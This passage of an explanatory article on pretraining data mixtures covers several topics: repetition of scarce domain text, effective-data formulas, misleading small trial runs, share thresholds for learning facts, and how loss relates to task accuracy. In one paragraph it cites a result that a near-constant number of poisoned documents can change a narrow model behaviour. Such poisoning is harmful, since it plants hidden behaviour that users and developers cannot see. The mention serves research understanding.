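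The best share of German text differed much more between model sizes than the best number of repeats. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter one. If these shares belong to full-length runs, of about 10 billion and 54 billion tokens, they correspond to 19 and 20 repeats. The larger model's run was about five times as long, so a fifth of the share repeated the German text about as often.

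### What a repeated token is worth

To predict the best share without trying them all, Sedova and colleagues convert repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

$$D_T = D_{\text{target}}\Big[1 + r_1\big(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\big)\Big]$$

The 1 inside the brackets is the first pass through the collection, which counts in full. The other term is the value of all later passes, and the fitted constant *r*₁ determines how quickly that value runs out. While *r* is small compared with *r*₁, each new pass is worth almost as much as the first. But all the later passes together can never be worth more than *r*₁ fresh ones. With an invented *r*₁ of 10, the values are:

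| Passes through the collection | Worth in fresh passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 9.5 |
| 40 | 10.8 |
| 150 | 11.0 |

In the example with 10 billion medical tokens, 150 passes would use 1.5 trillion training tokens but have the same effect as only 110 billion fresh medical tokens.

The next step adds the general text:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = (1-h)\,D_{\text{total}} + \tau D_T$$

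The first term counts the tokens of general text, all of which are fresh. The constant *τ* is the value of a token from the scarce domain relative to a general one, when the aim is a low loss on that domain. The predicted loss is then

$$L = E + \frac{A}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \gamma h$$

Here *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, *A* and *α* describe how the loss falls as effective data grows, and *γh* is a penalty that rises with the share. A larger share adds passes through the scarce text, and each pass helps less than the one before. A larger share also removes fresh general text and raises the penalty, both at a constant rate. The best share is the point beyond which another pass would lower the loss by less than these two effects would raise it.

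A second version of the formula covers several model sizes. It adds a term that falls as the model grows, because larger models generally predict better. It also multiplies *A* by a power of the model's size, so that a shortage of data hurts large models more.

Sedova and colleagues fitted the first version to the first half of each run and used it to predict the second half. On German, it explained 95% of the variation in loss, with extra weight on heavily repeated text. A rival formula that counted repeated tokens as fresh, as the standard mixing laws do, explained 78%. The formulas differed more in predicting the best share of German text. The first version was typically within a factor of 1.2, while the rival was off by a factor of four.

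Predictions for a larger model were much less reliable. When Sedova and colleagues left the largest model out of the fit, the second version explained 65% of the variation for German and 73% for mathematics. A better share of German data would have reached the same loss with 58% fewer training tokens than the share chosen using this version. For mathematics, the reduction would have been 24%.

The formula from Sedova and colleagues also leaves out the harm that overfitting can do. In it, the hundredth pass over the same text counts as useless, when that pass may be making the model worse. If the share stays the same and the run gets longer, effective data can only grow, so the predicted loss can only fall, but in the real runs with many repeats, the loss rose. Wang and Kanamori (2026) work through this calculation in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*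 and conclude that a formula needs a separate term for the harm. Theirs has one that grows with both the repetition count and model size.

### Broadening the domain instead of repeating it

A developer who is short of text can also define the domain more broadly. Sedova and colleagues tested this with web pages ranked by a quality classifier. The top 1% of their sample contained 26 million tokens, and wider bands contained up to 982 million. They trained models of about 100 million parameters on each band, mixed with ordinary web text, and measured the loss on the kind of text that the classifier's makers had used as examples of quality.

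After 30 billion tokens, the best model trained on pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles had a loss of 2.33. The best model trained on the top 1% had a higher loss, 2.80, even though its pages were better. When Sedova and colleagues cut all the collections to the same size, so that each was repeated about the same number of times, the strictest filter did best. Better pages did help, but in the longer runs the damage from repeating so few of them outweighed the benefit.

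How far to relax the filter depends on how long the model trains. Pages between the 95th and 99th percentiles gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion tokens, after which the wider band did better. With ten times as much text in every band, the narrower band kept the lower loss for all 30 billion tokens, because the model hardly had to repeat its text.

This suggests that a developer with a small set of clinical guidelines might do better to add textbooks and decent health websites than to repeat the guidelines fifty times. The experiment ranked pages by general quality, so it is only indirect evidence about medical text. Two developers who choose differently can both report 5% medical text, even though one counts only guidelines and the other counts anything about health.

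### Why small trials give the wrong share

Repetition can also make developers' short trial runs misleading. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). They mixed web text with one of two small collections, either WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens, or 120 million tokens of abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They trained models of five sizes, from 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters, and varied the small collection's share in steps of five percentage points until they found the best one.

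For the largest model, the best share of WikiText was 15% in a run of 3.74 billion tokens but 100% in a trial a sixteenth as long. A developer who used the trial's result for the longer run would have been off by 85 percentage points, which Zhou and colleagues report as an error of 0.85.

At a 15% share, the repetition formula gives 4.8 passes through WikiText in the full run, but less than a third of a pass in the 234-million-token trial. Even a trial trained only on WikiText would go through it just twice, so a trial of this size cannot show the effect of many repeats.

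Their remedy is to shrink the collection along with the run, a method that the developers of *MiniMax-01* had used before them. For a trial of one sixteenth the length, they keep one sixteenth of the WikiText documents, about 7.3 million tokens. If *S* is the factor by which they shrink both, it cancels out:

$$\frac{h \times D_{\text{total}}/S}{D_{\text{target}}/S} = \frac{h \times D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

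At every share, the domain text now repeats as many times in the trial as in the full run. With this change, a single short trial of the largest model came within 0.10 of the best share for WikiText and within 0.15 for PubMed, where the unmatched trial was off by 0.70.

An error of 0.10 is large when the shares are this small. The matched trial pointed to 5% WikiText, a third of the best share of 15%, and to 5% PubMed when the best share was 20%. The other models' matched trials also tended to point to too little specialist text. A trial with a sixteenth of the documents repeats them the right number of times but contains far less distinct material to learn from, which probably makes the specialist text look less useful than it is.

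This weakness is worst for the smallest model, which has 30 million parameters. Its best share of WikiText in the full run was 75%, or 24 repeats. The matched trial gave 20%, which is 55 percentage points too low, while the ordinary trial gave 100%, which is only 25 points too high. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method works only above a certain model size, between 30 million and 124 million parameters in their experiments.

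The matched method's advantage is also smaller if the developer can run a second ordinary trial, so matching is mainly a way to save computation. When Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary trials at two lengths and extrapolated the best repetition counts, the error for the largest model on WikiText fell from 0.85 to 0.09. The two trials together used about 19% as many tokens as the full run, compared with 6% for one matched trial. Using four lengths reduced the error to 0.014, lower than with the matched method, but the trials then used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

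One matched trial was no longer enough when the mixture contained both WikiText and PubMed. For a model with 757 million parameters, it gave 7.5% for each collection, but the best mixture found had 17.5% of each. Adding a second matched trial, twice as long, corrected this error.

### How the best share falls as training grows

Sedova and colleagues found that the best repetition count rises with the length of the run, while Zhou and colleagues found that the best share falls. Both can be true, because the share is the repetition count multiplied by *D*<sub>target</sub> and divided by *D*<sub>total</sub>. If a run becomes sixteen times as long and the best repetition count only doubles, the best share falls to an eighth. The WikiText results show this for the largest model, with repetition counts worked out from the published shares:

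| Tokens in the run | Best share, 30M model | Repeats | Best share, 1.17B model | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 468 million | 95% | 3.8 | 70% | 2.8 |
| 935 million | 90% | 7.2 | 30% | 2.4 |
| 1.87 billion | 75% | 12.0 | 30% | 4.8 |
| 3.74 billion | 75% | 24.0 | 15% | 4.8 |

For the small model, the best repetition count rose almost as fast as the length of the training run, so the domain text's share of the mixture fell only to 75%. For the large model, the best count rose slowly and unevenly, and the share fell by 85 percentage points.

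The two teams' best repetition counts are also closer than they look once tokens per parameter are taken into account. Zhou and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens, so their 1.17-billion-parameter model had only about three tokens per parameter in the longest run, and its best count was about five. Their 30-million-parameter model had 125 tokens per parameter and a best count of 24. The main runs of Sedova and colleagues had about 100 tokens per parameter and best counts of 15 to 20. A model with many parameters and little training text memorises easily, which would explain the pattern.

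Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* that whether larger models do best with fewer repeats of domain data depends on how long they train. When all models trained on the same number of tokens, the best repetition count fell as model size grew. When the number of tokens increased in proportion to model size, which is closer to how developers train large models, the best count rose slightly.

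Li and colleagues used more than 100 tokens per parameter, yet their best counts were lower than those of Sedova and colleagues: five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. Collection size probably explains much of the gap. Li and colleagues used collections that were 2.5% to 10% of the size of the whole run. In one experiment by Sedova and colleagues with two scarce domains, the best count also stayed below seven when the combined size of the collections was 10% of the run, but it reached about 30 when their combined size was 0.4%. Within their own narrower range, however, Li and colleagues found that collection size hardly affected the best count.

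If three or four repeats are best for medical text whatever the size of the collection, as that last result suggests, the best share is between 7.5% and 10% when the collection is a fortieth the size of the training run, and between 30% and 40% when it is a tenth. The best share can therefore be four times as large for the same model, length of training and kind of text, because the developer has four times as much text.

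Li and colleagues also tested the four-repeat rule one domain at a time, replacing fresh text with repeated text while keeping the domain's share fixed. Repeating mathematics four times raised the loss only a little. With Wikipedia, the loss rose sharply after two repeats, and medical text behaved more like Wikipedia than mathematics. Fewer repeats were enough to do harm when the learning rate, which determines how strongly each batch of text changes the model, started to fall early in the run.

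### Larger models and sparse models

All these experiments were small. Sedova and colleagues tested models of up to 805 million parameters and say it is still unclear whether their fitted numbers apply to models with several billion. The longest run by Zhou and colleagues used 3.84 billion tokens, and a 15-trillion-token run is about 4,000 times as long. If between five and twenty repeats were best at that length, a collection of 10 billion medical tokens should make up between 0.3% and 1.3% of the mixture. These experiments don't show where in that range the best share lies, or whether it lies there at all. A 10% share would repeat the collection 150 times, far more than these results support.

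Using the wrong repetition count can raise the loss considerably. Wang and Kanamori trained models on 100 million tokens of PubMed text or American case law, repeated to make up 80% of the training data. More repeats also meant a longer run, so the results don't separate the effects of repetition and run length. For a model with 520 million parameters, the best count they tried was 8 for PubMed and 12 for case law. Using the best count for an 80-million-parameter model instead raised the loss by 0.85 on PubMed and 2.49 on case law. The high share makes this an extreme case, but a sixfold increase in model size was enough to cause it.

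The effect of repetition also depends on the model's design. Most of this evidence comes from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, while many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Jha and colleagues compared the two kinds with up to 1 billion parameters in use per token and up to 8.5 billion in total. With 80 million parameters in use, dense models could be trained on about eight repeats before the loss rose noticeably, but mixture-of-experts models began to get worse at four. At 32 repeats, the mixture-of-experts models, which usually do better, did worse than the dense models. The damage grew with the total number of parameters, including those idle for any given token, so a repetition count that is safe in a dense trial model could still harm a mixture-of-experts model.

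Jha and colleagues found two ways to limit the damage from repetition. The first was to keep the repeated text to a small share of the mixture. When repeated scientific papers were mixed with fresh web text, this made the loss on scientific text rise much less. It didn't help with repeated code, perhaps because web pages have less in common with code. The second was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so makes memorising harder. With enough dropout, mixture-of-experts models outperformed dense ones even at 64 repeats, though no method did as well as fresh text.

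## When a domain's share is too small for its facts to be learned

A model that sees a text too often can overfit, but it can also see a text thousands of times and learn almost nothing from it if the domain's share of the training data is too small for the size of the model. The model learns hardly any of the domain's facts until the share reaches some threshold, and learns a large part of them once the share is a little above it. Most mixing laws are smooth curves, so a law fitted only to mixtures below the threshold would not predict this jump.

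### An experiment with invented people

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment on this for *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They generated biographies of people who don't exist, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer chosen at random so that a model couldn't work them out from anything else it knew. Each time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences were in a new order with new wording, so the model had to learn the facts rather than just memorise a string of words. The rest of the mixture was FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages.

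To score a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted its answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, in this case "St. Louis, MO". Random guessing would score 0.44% on average. The models followed the design of Pythia, an open model family, and ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The table gives the results for a 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. The scores are averages over three runs.

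| Share of biographies | Approximate exposures per biography | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

When a model with 410 million parameters was trained on a mixture that included 1.28 million biographies, its accuracy in recalling them stayed near zero up to a 30% share, then reached 80% at a 40% share. The loss on biographies also changed abruptly, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jump. When Gu and colleagues held the share fixed and varied the model's size, small models recalled almost nothing, and accuracy rose above 60% once the model passed a certain size, which was larger for smaller shares.

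In the table, a larger share also means more exposures, so either could explain the higher accuracy. To separate the two, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model at a 20% share for sixteen times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy was still near zero, whereas at a 40% share it had recalled 40% of the facts after about 400 exposures.

They also measured how many training steps the small model needed to reach a given accuracy. At shares above 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the number of steps, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 40%, the number of steps grew much faster as the share fell. At a 25% share, the model needed more than twice as many steps as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares.

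### Why the model learns something else instead

The small model has enough capacity to store the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic biographies alone and found that they could store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 70 million parameters can hold 140 million bits. The five facts in a biography take about 46 bits, based on the number of possible values for each fact. All 320,000 biographies therefore need only about 15 million bits.

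Gu and colleagues explain the result by comparing training to the knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag of limited size with the items worth most for the space they take. The bag is the model's capacity, and an item's worth is how much it lowers the average loss over the whole mixture. Each additional biography stored lowers the loss by about the same amount, because the facts are equally common and knowing one doesn't help the model predict another. Web text has diminishing returns, because the model learns the most widely useful things first. The model therefore stores no biographies until they are worth more than the least useful web knowledge that still fits.

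An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a jump. Suppose a model has room for five units of knowledge and the biographies would fill two of them. Each unit of biographies lowers the loss on biographies by 0.4. The first unit of web knowledge lowers the loss on web text by 1, the second by 1/2, the third by 1/3, and so on. Training minimises the average loss over the mixture, so each reduction is multiplied by its own domain's share.

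| Share of biographies | Value of a unit of biographies | Value of the fourth web unit | Value of the fifth web unit | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 | Five web units |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.175 | 0.14 | Five web units |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 | Three web units and all the biographies |

The model goes from learning none of the biographies to learning all of them somewhere between a 30% and a 40% share. Longer training changes none of these values, because it adds biographies and web pages in the same proportion. But a larger model, with room for twelve units, learns all the biographies even at a 20% share, because an eleventh unit of web knowledge would be worth only 0.073, less than the 0.08 for a unit of biographies.

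Domains compete for capacity in the same way in the mixing law of Dai and Zheng, where the loss falls smoothly as a domain's share grows because its skills differ in frequency. The invented biographies are all equally common, so they all become worth learning at the same share.

### How the threshold depends on model size

The threshold follows from how fast the returns on web text diminish. If the loss on web text falls with the model's capacity *M* as *C* + *A*/*M*<sup>α</sup>, then one more unit of capacity lowers it by α*A*/*M*<sup>α+1</sup>. Let *r* be the share of the biographies and *p* the frequency of each fact within them. A unit of capacity spent on biographies is then worth *r* × *p*. When the share is small, web text makes up nearly the whole mixture, and the two values are equal at

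$$r_{\text{threshold}} \approx \frac{\alpha A}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

The threshold share therefore falls as a power law in model size. The threshold for *r* × *p*, the frequency of one fact in the whole mixture, falls in the same way.

To test this, Gu and colleagues gave 10,000 biographies a 1% share but made some far more common than others. For each model size, they looked for the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. This frequency fell as the model grew, with an exponent of 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 they had predicted from the loss on web text. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about fourteen times rarer.

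The formula fits the two main experiments less well. The 410-million-parameter model was almost six times the size of the small one and was trained on four times as many biographies, so its threshold share should have been less than half the small model's, but it was slightly higher. The formula assumes that the model has trained for long enough, and at a 30% share the larger model had trained on each biography only about 75 times, which may explain part of the gap.

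Because the threshold applies to *r* × *p*, the effect of doubling a domain's share can depend on how it is doubled. Showing the model the same medical articles twice as often doubles the frequency of every fact in them. Adding an equal amount of text about other diseases also doubles the share, but the frequency of each original fact stays the same.

### Real facts and a simple skill

To test real knowledge, Gu and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in a training corpus, which is difficult to count. They tested models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on about 14,000 questions and found, for each model, the popularity above which it answered at least 60% correctly. Within each family, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, though the exponent differed between families. Page views are a rough measure of frequency,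 and the study did not vary the training mixture, so it is better evidence that larger models learn rarer facts than that a domain's share affects whether its facts are learned.

The jump also appeared when models learned a skill instead of facts. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points, and mixed the collection with FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy on new slope problems stayed low until the collection's share or the model's size passed a threshold. In a typical run with a 40% share, the model saw fewer than 5% of the possible problems but solved 60% of the test problems, so it had learned the procedure rather than memorised answers. The procedure is very simple and has a fixed format, and harder kinds of reasoning may behave differently.

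### Learning more without changing the share

If each fact's frequency is what matters, a developer can raise it without giving the domain a larger share. The simplest way is to throw some of the facts away. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model, keeping the biographies at 20% of the mixture throughout:

| Biographies kept | Facts recalled, as a percentage of the full set |
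|---|---|
| 1,280,000 (all) | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

The model learned practically none of the biographies when trained on the full set, but removing almost half of them let it learn about 40% of the full set. Putting 80,000 back undid nearly all of the gain. Raising the full set's share of the training mixture to 30% didn't help at all, and it lowered the model's scores on general tests of language and common sense by about two percentage points, roughly twice the drop in the runs in the table.

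The second remedy is to state the facts more briefly. Gu and colleagues continued training a Pythia model on data that was 10% biographical text, made up of the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies and ten paraphrases of each. They then added short entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation, and made fewer passes through the collection to keep its share at 10%. When the entries totalled a tenth of the length of the original texts, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned about four times as many birth dates. When they totalled three tenths, it learned about twenty times as many. Dropping half the biographies instead gave a fourfold gain.

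The model cannot learn the facts that the developer drops, and the short entries help only with the facts someone included in them. But the results show that two models with the same architecture and the same 10% share can differ twentyfold in how much they learn from a domain.

Later work supports the first remedy more generally. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the training text contains more factual information than a model can hold, the model stores less than its capacity allows. In a summary of the work, Talwar adds that the problem is worse when some facts are much more common than others. The paper's method uses the training loss to select text, aiming to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies.

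### How often a fact has to appear

Researchers had linked recall to frequency before these experiments. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000. To test whether the documents were the cause, they trained a smaller model with and without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had originally had many.

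The rest of the mixture also affects how much a model learns from the useful text. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, useful biographies made up one eighth of the training tokens and "junk" text made up the rest. After 100 exposures per fact, the model had stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as a model trained without the junk. The gap shrank to threefold with 300 exposures and 1.3-fold with 1,000. Extra exposures therefore helped, whereas in the experiment by Gu and colleagues, 3,000 made no difference. A likely reason is that junk contains little worth storing, while educational web pages always contain more to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the twentyfold gap to twofold, again without changing the text's share of the mixture.

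In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on simple facts, such as who someone's father is, and on facts that follow from them by a rule, such as who someone's grandmother is. Small models generally needed a balanced mixture of the two kinds to tell true simple facts from false ones, while larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. When the share of each kind was fixed, adding more rules led to more errors on the simple facts.

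In ordinary models, recall usually rises gradually with frequency. For *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They fitted

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The other letters are fitted constants. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the formula explained 60% of the variation in quality. On this curve, more text on a topic helps most when a model is right about half the time and does little for topics it hardly knows or already knows well.

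Average recall in a domain can rise smoothly even if the model learns each fact only above a threshold frequency. Facts in a real domain vary in frequency, so they pass the threshold at different points as the domain's share grows. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) gives rough thresholds for references to scientific papers. A model began to recall a paper's details, instead of making them up, at about 90 citations, and recalled them almost word for word above 1,248.

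### Share against absolute count

Whether a model remembers a fact depends on how much text it trains on and when the fact appears, as well as how many times it appears. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into training text between 1 and 256 times each. With the same number of copies, models with 8 billion parameters remembered the insertions less well after training on 500 billion tokens than after training on 100 billion. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, a smaller model had forgotten them by the end. When they came only in the last quarter, it remembered more than when they were spread evenly.

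By contrast, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of documents needed to change one narrow behaviour of a model is nearly constant, regardless of corpus size.

The two findings are easier to reconcile once model size is taken into account. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, the corpus grew but the model didn't, so each inserted text became rarer while the threshold stayed the same. Developers who build a larger model normally train it on more text as well. If both grow tenfold, a fixed set of documents becomes ten times rarer, but by the measured exponent the model can learn things about fourteen times rarer than before, so a number of documents that was enough for the small model should also be enough for the large one. Gu and colleagues derived their formula for facts, so applying it to behaviour is a guess, but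 it fits both results.

A narrow behaviour and a broad field also differ in how much the model has to learn. A narrow behaviour takes up little capacity, and all the documents that teach it reinforce the same thing. A field like medicine consists of a huge number of separate facts, and an article about one drug interaction does little to teach the others. Learning broad factual knowledge therefore depends on the domain's share, divided among its facts, relative to the size of the model. The number of documents is a better guide for a single distinctive pattern, and those documents may still have an effect even if they make up a low percentage of the data.

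### From small models to large ones

We can infer little about the percentage that a commercial model needs from a 20% threshold in a 70-million-parameter model. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of jump in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but those runs used only 10,000 or 20,000 biographies and at most 2 billion tokens. The runs show that larger models can have a threshold, but they don't show where it would be in a full-length run.

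*Hubble* suggests that larger models can learn much rarer facts. With 16 copies in 100 billion tokens, an inserted biography came up about once every 6 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model got missing details right almost every time when the question supplied most of the other details. In the failed 20% runs by Gu and colleagues, each biography came up about once every 160 million tokens, nearly 40 times as often. The *Hubble* model was more than 100 times larger, so by the measured exponent it should be able to learn facts more than 200 times rarer. This is only a rough check on the power law, because the *Hubble* test was easier and accuracy was much lower when the question gave only a name.

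In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested 93 open models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, but even the largest model could not reliably name both the specialism and a real work of computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. Newer models showed no statistically significant improvement over older ones of the same size, although models have improved rapidly at reasoning. Even with better training methods, models evidently still need enough parameters to store rare facts.

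Better-known facts may not need a larger share. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that the leading models it covers had stored nearly all the facts in its test but failed to produce 26% to 34% of them when answering directly. When the models reasoned before answering, the failures fell to 11% or 12%, so reasoning recovered most of the missed facts with no change to the mixture. More training text on those facts might also make them easier to recall.

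The threshold also makes small trial runs unreliable for domains that are rich in facts. A proxy model below the threshold scores near zero at both a 5% and a 15% share, even if a larger model would perform very differently at the two shares. The developer could wrongly conclude that the domain's text is useless and cut its share further. Predicting which individual texts a large model will memorise is also difficult. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, lists this as an open problem after an earlier attempt with smaller and partly trained models fell short. A developer can reduce the risk of misjudging a domain by testing at several model sizes and scoring common and rare facts separately, since an average over the whole domain can rise while the rare facts remain unlearned.

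## From domain loss to correct answers on domain tasks

A developer can use a mixing law to estimate how well a model will predict medical text, but a doctor who uses the model needs correct answers. When developers enlarge a model or train it for longer on the same data, a lower loss usually goes with better answers. This link is much weaker when they change the mixture proportions.

### Why two models with the same loss can score differently

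Most tokens in a medical text are ordinary words, so they largely determine its average loss. An exam may depend on the few tokens that name a drug, a dose or a diagnosis. Suppose that 5% of the tokens in a set of medical papers carry facts of this kind, and that two models have these average losses (the numbers are invented):

| | Ordinary tokens (95%) | Factual tokens (5%) | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
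| Model A | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Model B | 2.10 | 1.10 | 2.05 |

The two models have the same medical loss, but Model A's loss of 3.00 on the right token means it gives that token a probability of about 5%, while Model B's loss of 1.10 means about 33%. Model B should therefore do far better in an exam on drugs. Model A might come from a mixture full of chatty health pages, and Model B from one with more textbooks.

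Scores can also jump while the loss changes smoothly. In a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is typically the option with the highest probability. If the most likely wrong option stays at 35%, raising the correct option from 20% to 34% lowers the loss by 0.53 but leaves the answer wrong. Raising it from 34% to 36% lowers the loss by only 0.06 but makes the answer correct.

A third reason is that the validation text may not resemble the task. Research papers rarely contain a description of a patient followed by a question about what to do next, as an exam does, so a low loss on papers is only indirect evidence of how well the model will do on the exam.

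### Loss as a guide when the data stays the same

The best-known case for trusting loss comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public corpora, and compared each model's loss on web text with its average error, the fraction of wrong answers, on 17 tasks. The error followed a smooth curve:

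$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *ε* is the error of a model with a very high loss, and *k* and *γ* are fitted constants. Using a twentieth of the computation needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the researchers predicted its average error to within 0.05% of the true value on one corpus, 0.14% on another and 2.94% on the third.

Predictions for single tasks were much worse than predictions for the average. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description, the predicted error was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the corpus. Averaging presumably cancels much of the noise in individual tests. But when Gadre and colleagues left one model of 1.4 billion parameters out of the fit, the error in the predicted average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They had also chosen the 17 tasks because a small model could beat guessing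 on them by at least ten points.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 tasks from which those 17 were drawn. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or got worse. Some of these tasks were probably too hard for the models (MMLU scores, for example, were close to chance), so the 39% may not apply to today's much larger models. But the accurate predictions were for averages across tasks, and a buyer who cares about one medical exam needs a prediction for a single task.

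Details of the test matter too. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in experiments by Gadre and colleagues but followed a smooth curve in another team's experiments, which used more answer choices per question.

### What happens when the mixture changes

All the accurate predictions above compare models trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examines what else affects the link, using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. It plots each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to a set of tasks. Models trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, whatever their size. Even Mamba, whose design differs greatly from the usual one, stayed close to it. Changing the training data moved models to a different curve, and even removing duplicates from a corpus shifted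 the curve slightly. Two mixtures can therefore give the same loss on general text but different losses on the answers, even before accounting for any jumps in accuracy.

The choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between corpora. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, Lourie and colleagues found that models trained on RedPajama did better than models trained on C4 with the same loss on web text. When they compared models with the same loss on program code instead, the C4 models did better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later guide, recommends loss as a stand-in for ability only while the training data is fixed, and leaves open how to choose the data.

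The most direct measurements for mixtures come from Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*. They trained 510-million-parameter models on different mixtures of seven domains and compared the models' losses with their average accuracy on ten tasks. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that lower loss always went with higher accuracy, and 0 means that the two were unrelated.

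| Text used to measure the loss | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers from four other tasks | 0.84 |
| C4 web pages | 0.77 |
| Other web pages (Common Crawl) | 0.74 |
| Books | 0.57 |
| Wikipedia | 0.05 |
| Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site | −0.09 |
| Scientific papers | −0.23 |
| Program code | −0.34 |
| Average loss over the seven domains | 0.28 |

The loss on task text predicted results on the ten test tasks well, even though the text came from other tasks. The average loss over the training domains, which many mixing methods minimise, predicted them poorly. The ten tasks cover general knowledge, reading and common sense, so the negative figure for scientific papers doesn't mean that the loss on medical papers is useless for predicting medical exam results. The figure is probably negative because a mixture with more papers has less of the web text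 that helps with these tasks.

Loss on a test's own text can predict accuracy on other tests better than accuracy on that test. Loss on the text of ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, had a correlation of 0.85 with average accuracy on the ten tasks but only 0.45 with accuracy on ARC-Challenge itself. Models of this size answer few of these questions correctly except by luck, which would make their scores mostly noise.

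Belenki and colleagues then trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, using eight mixtures. They took three of these from earlier papers, including one from DoGE, another method based on small proxy models.

| Mixture | Perplexity on training domains | Perplexity on task text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for training domains | 8.04 | 22.89 | 35.2% |
| DoGE | 8.07 | 22.56 | 35.4% |
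| Uniform | 8.08 | 22.86 | 35.9% |
| DoReMi | 8.16 | 22.32 | 36.4% |
| Proportional | 8.45 | 20.81 | 37.0% |
| From the law of Ye and colleagues | 8.48 | 22.69 | 35.3% |
| Tuned for both kinds of text | 9.26 | 20.59 | 38.3% |
| Tuned for task text | 10.44 | 19.96 | 38.2% |

The model that best predicted the training domains had the lowest accuracy, and the one that predicted them worst came within 0.1 points of the highest accuracy. Perplexity on the training domains and accuracy rose together down the first seven rows, with one exception, whereas a developer would want accuracy to rise as perplexity falls. Accuracy varied by only about three points overall, so chance may account for some of the smaller gaps.

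### Choosing topic shares for a test

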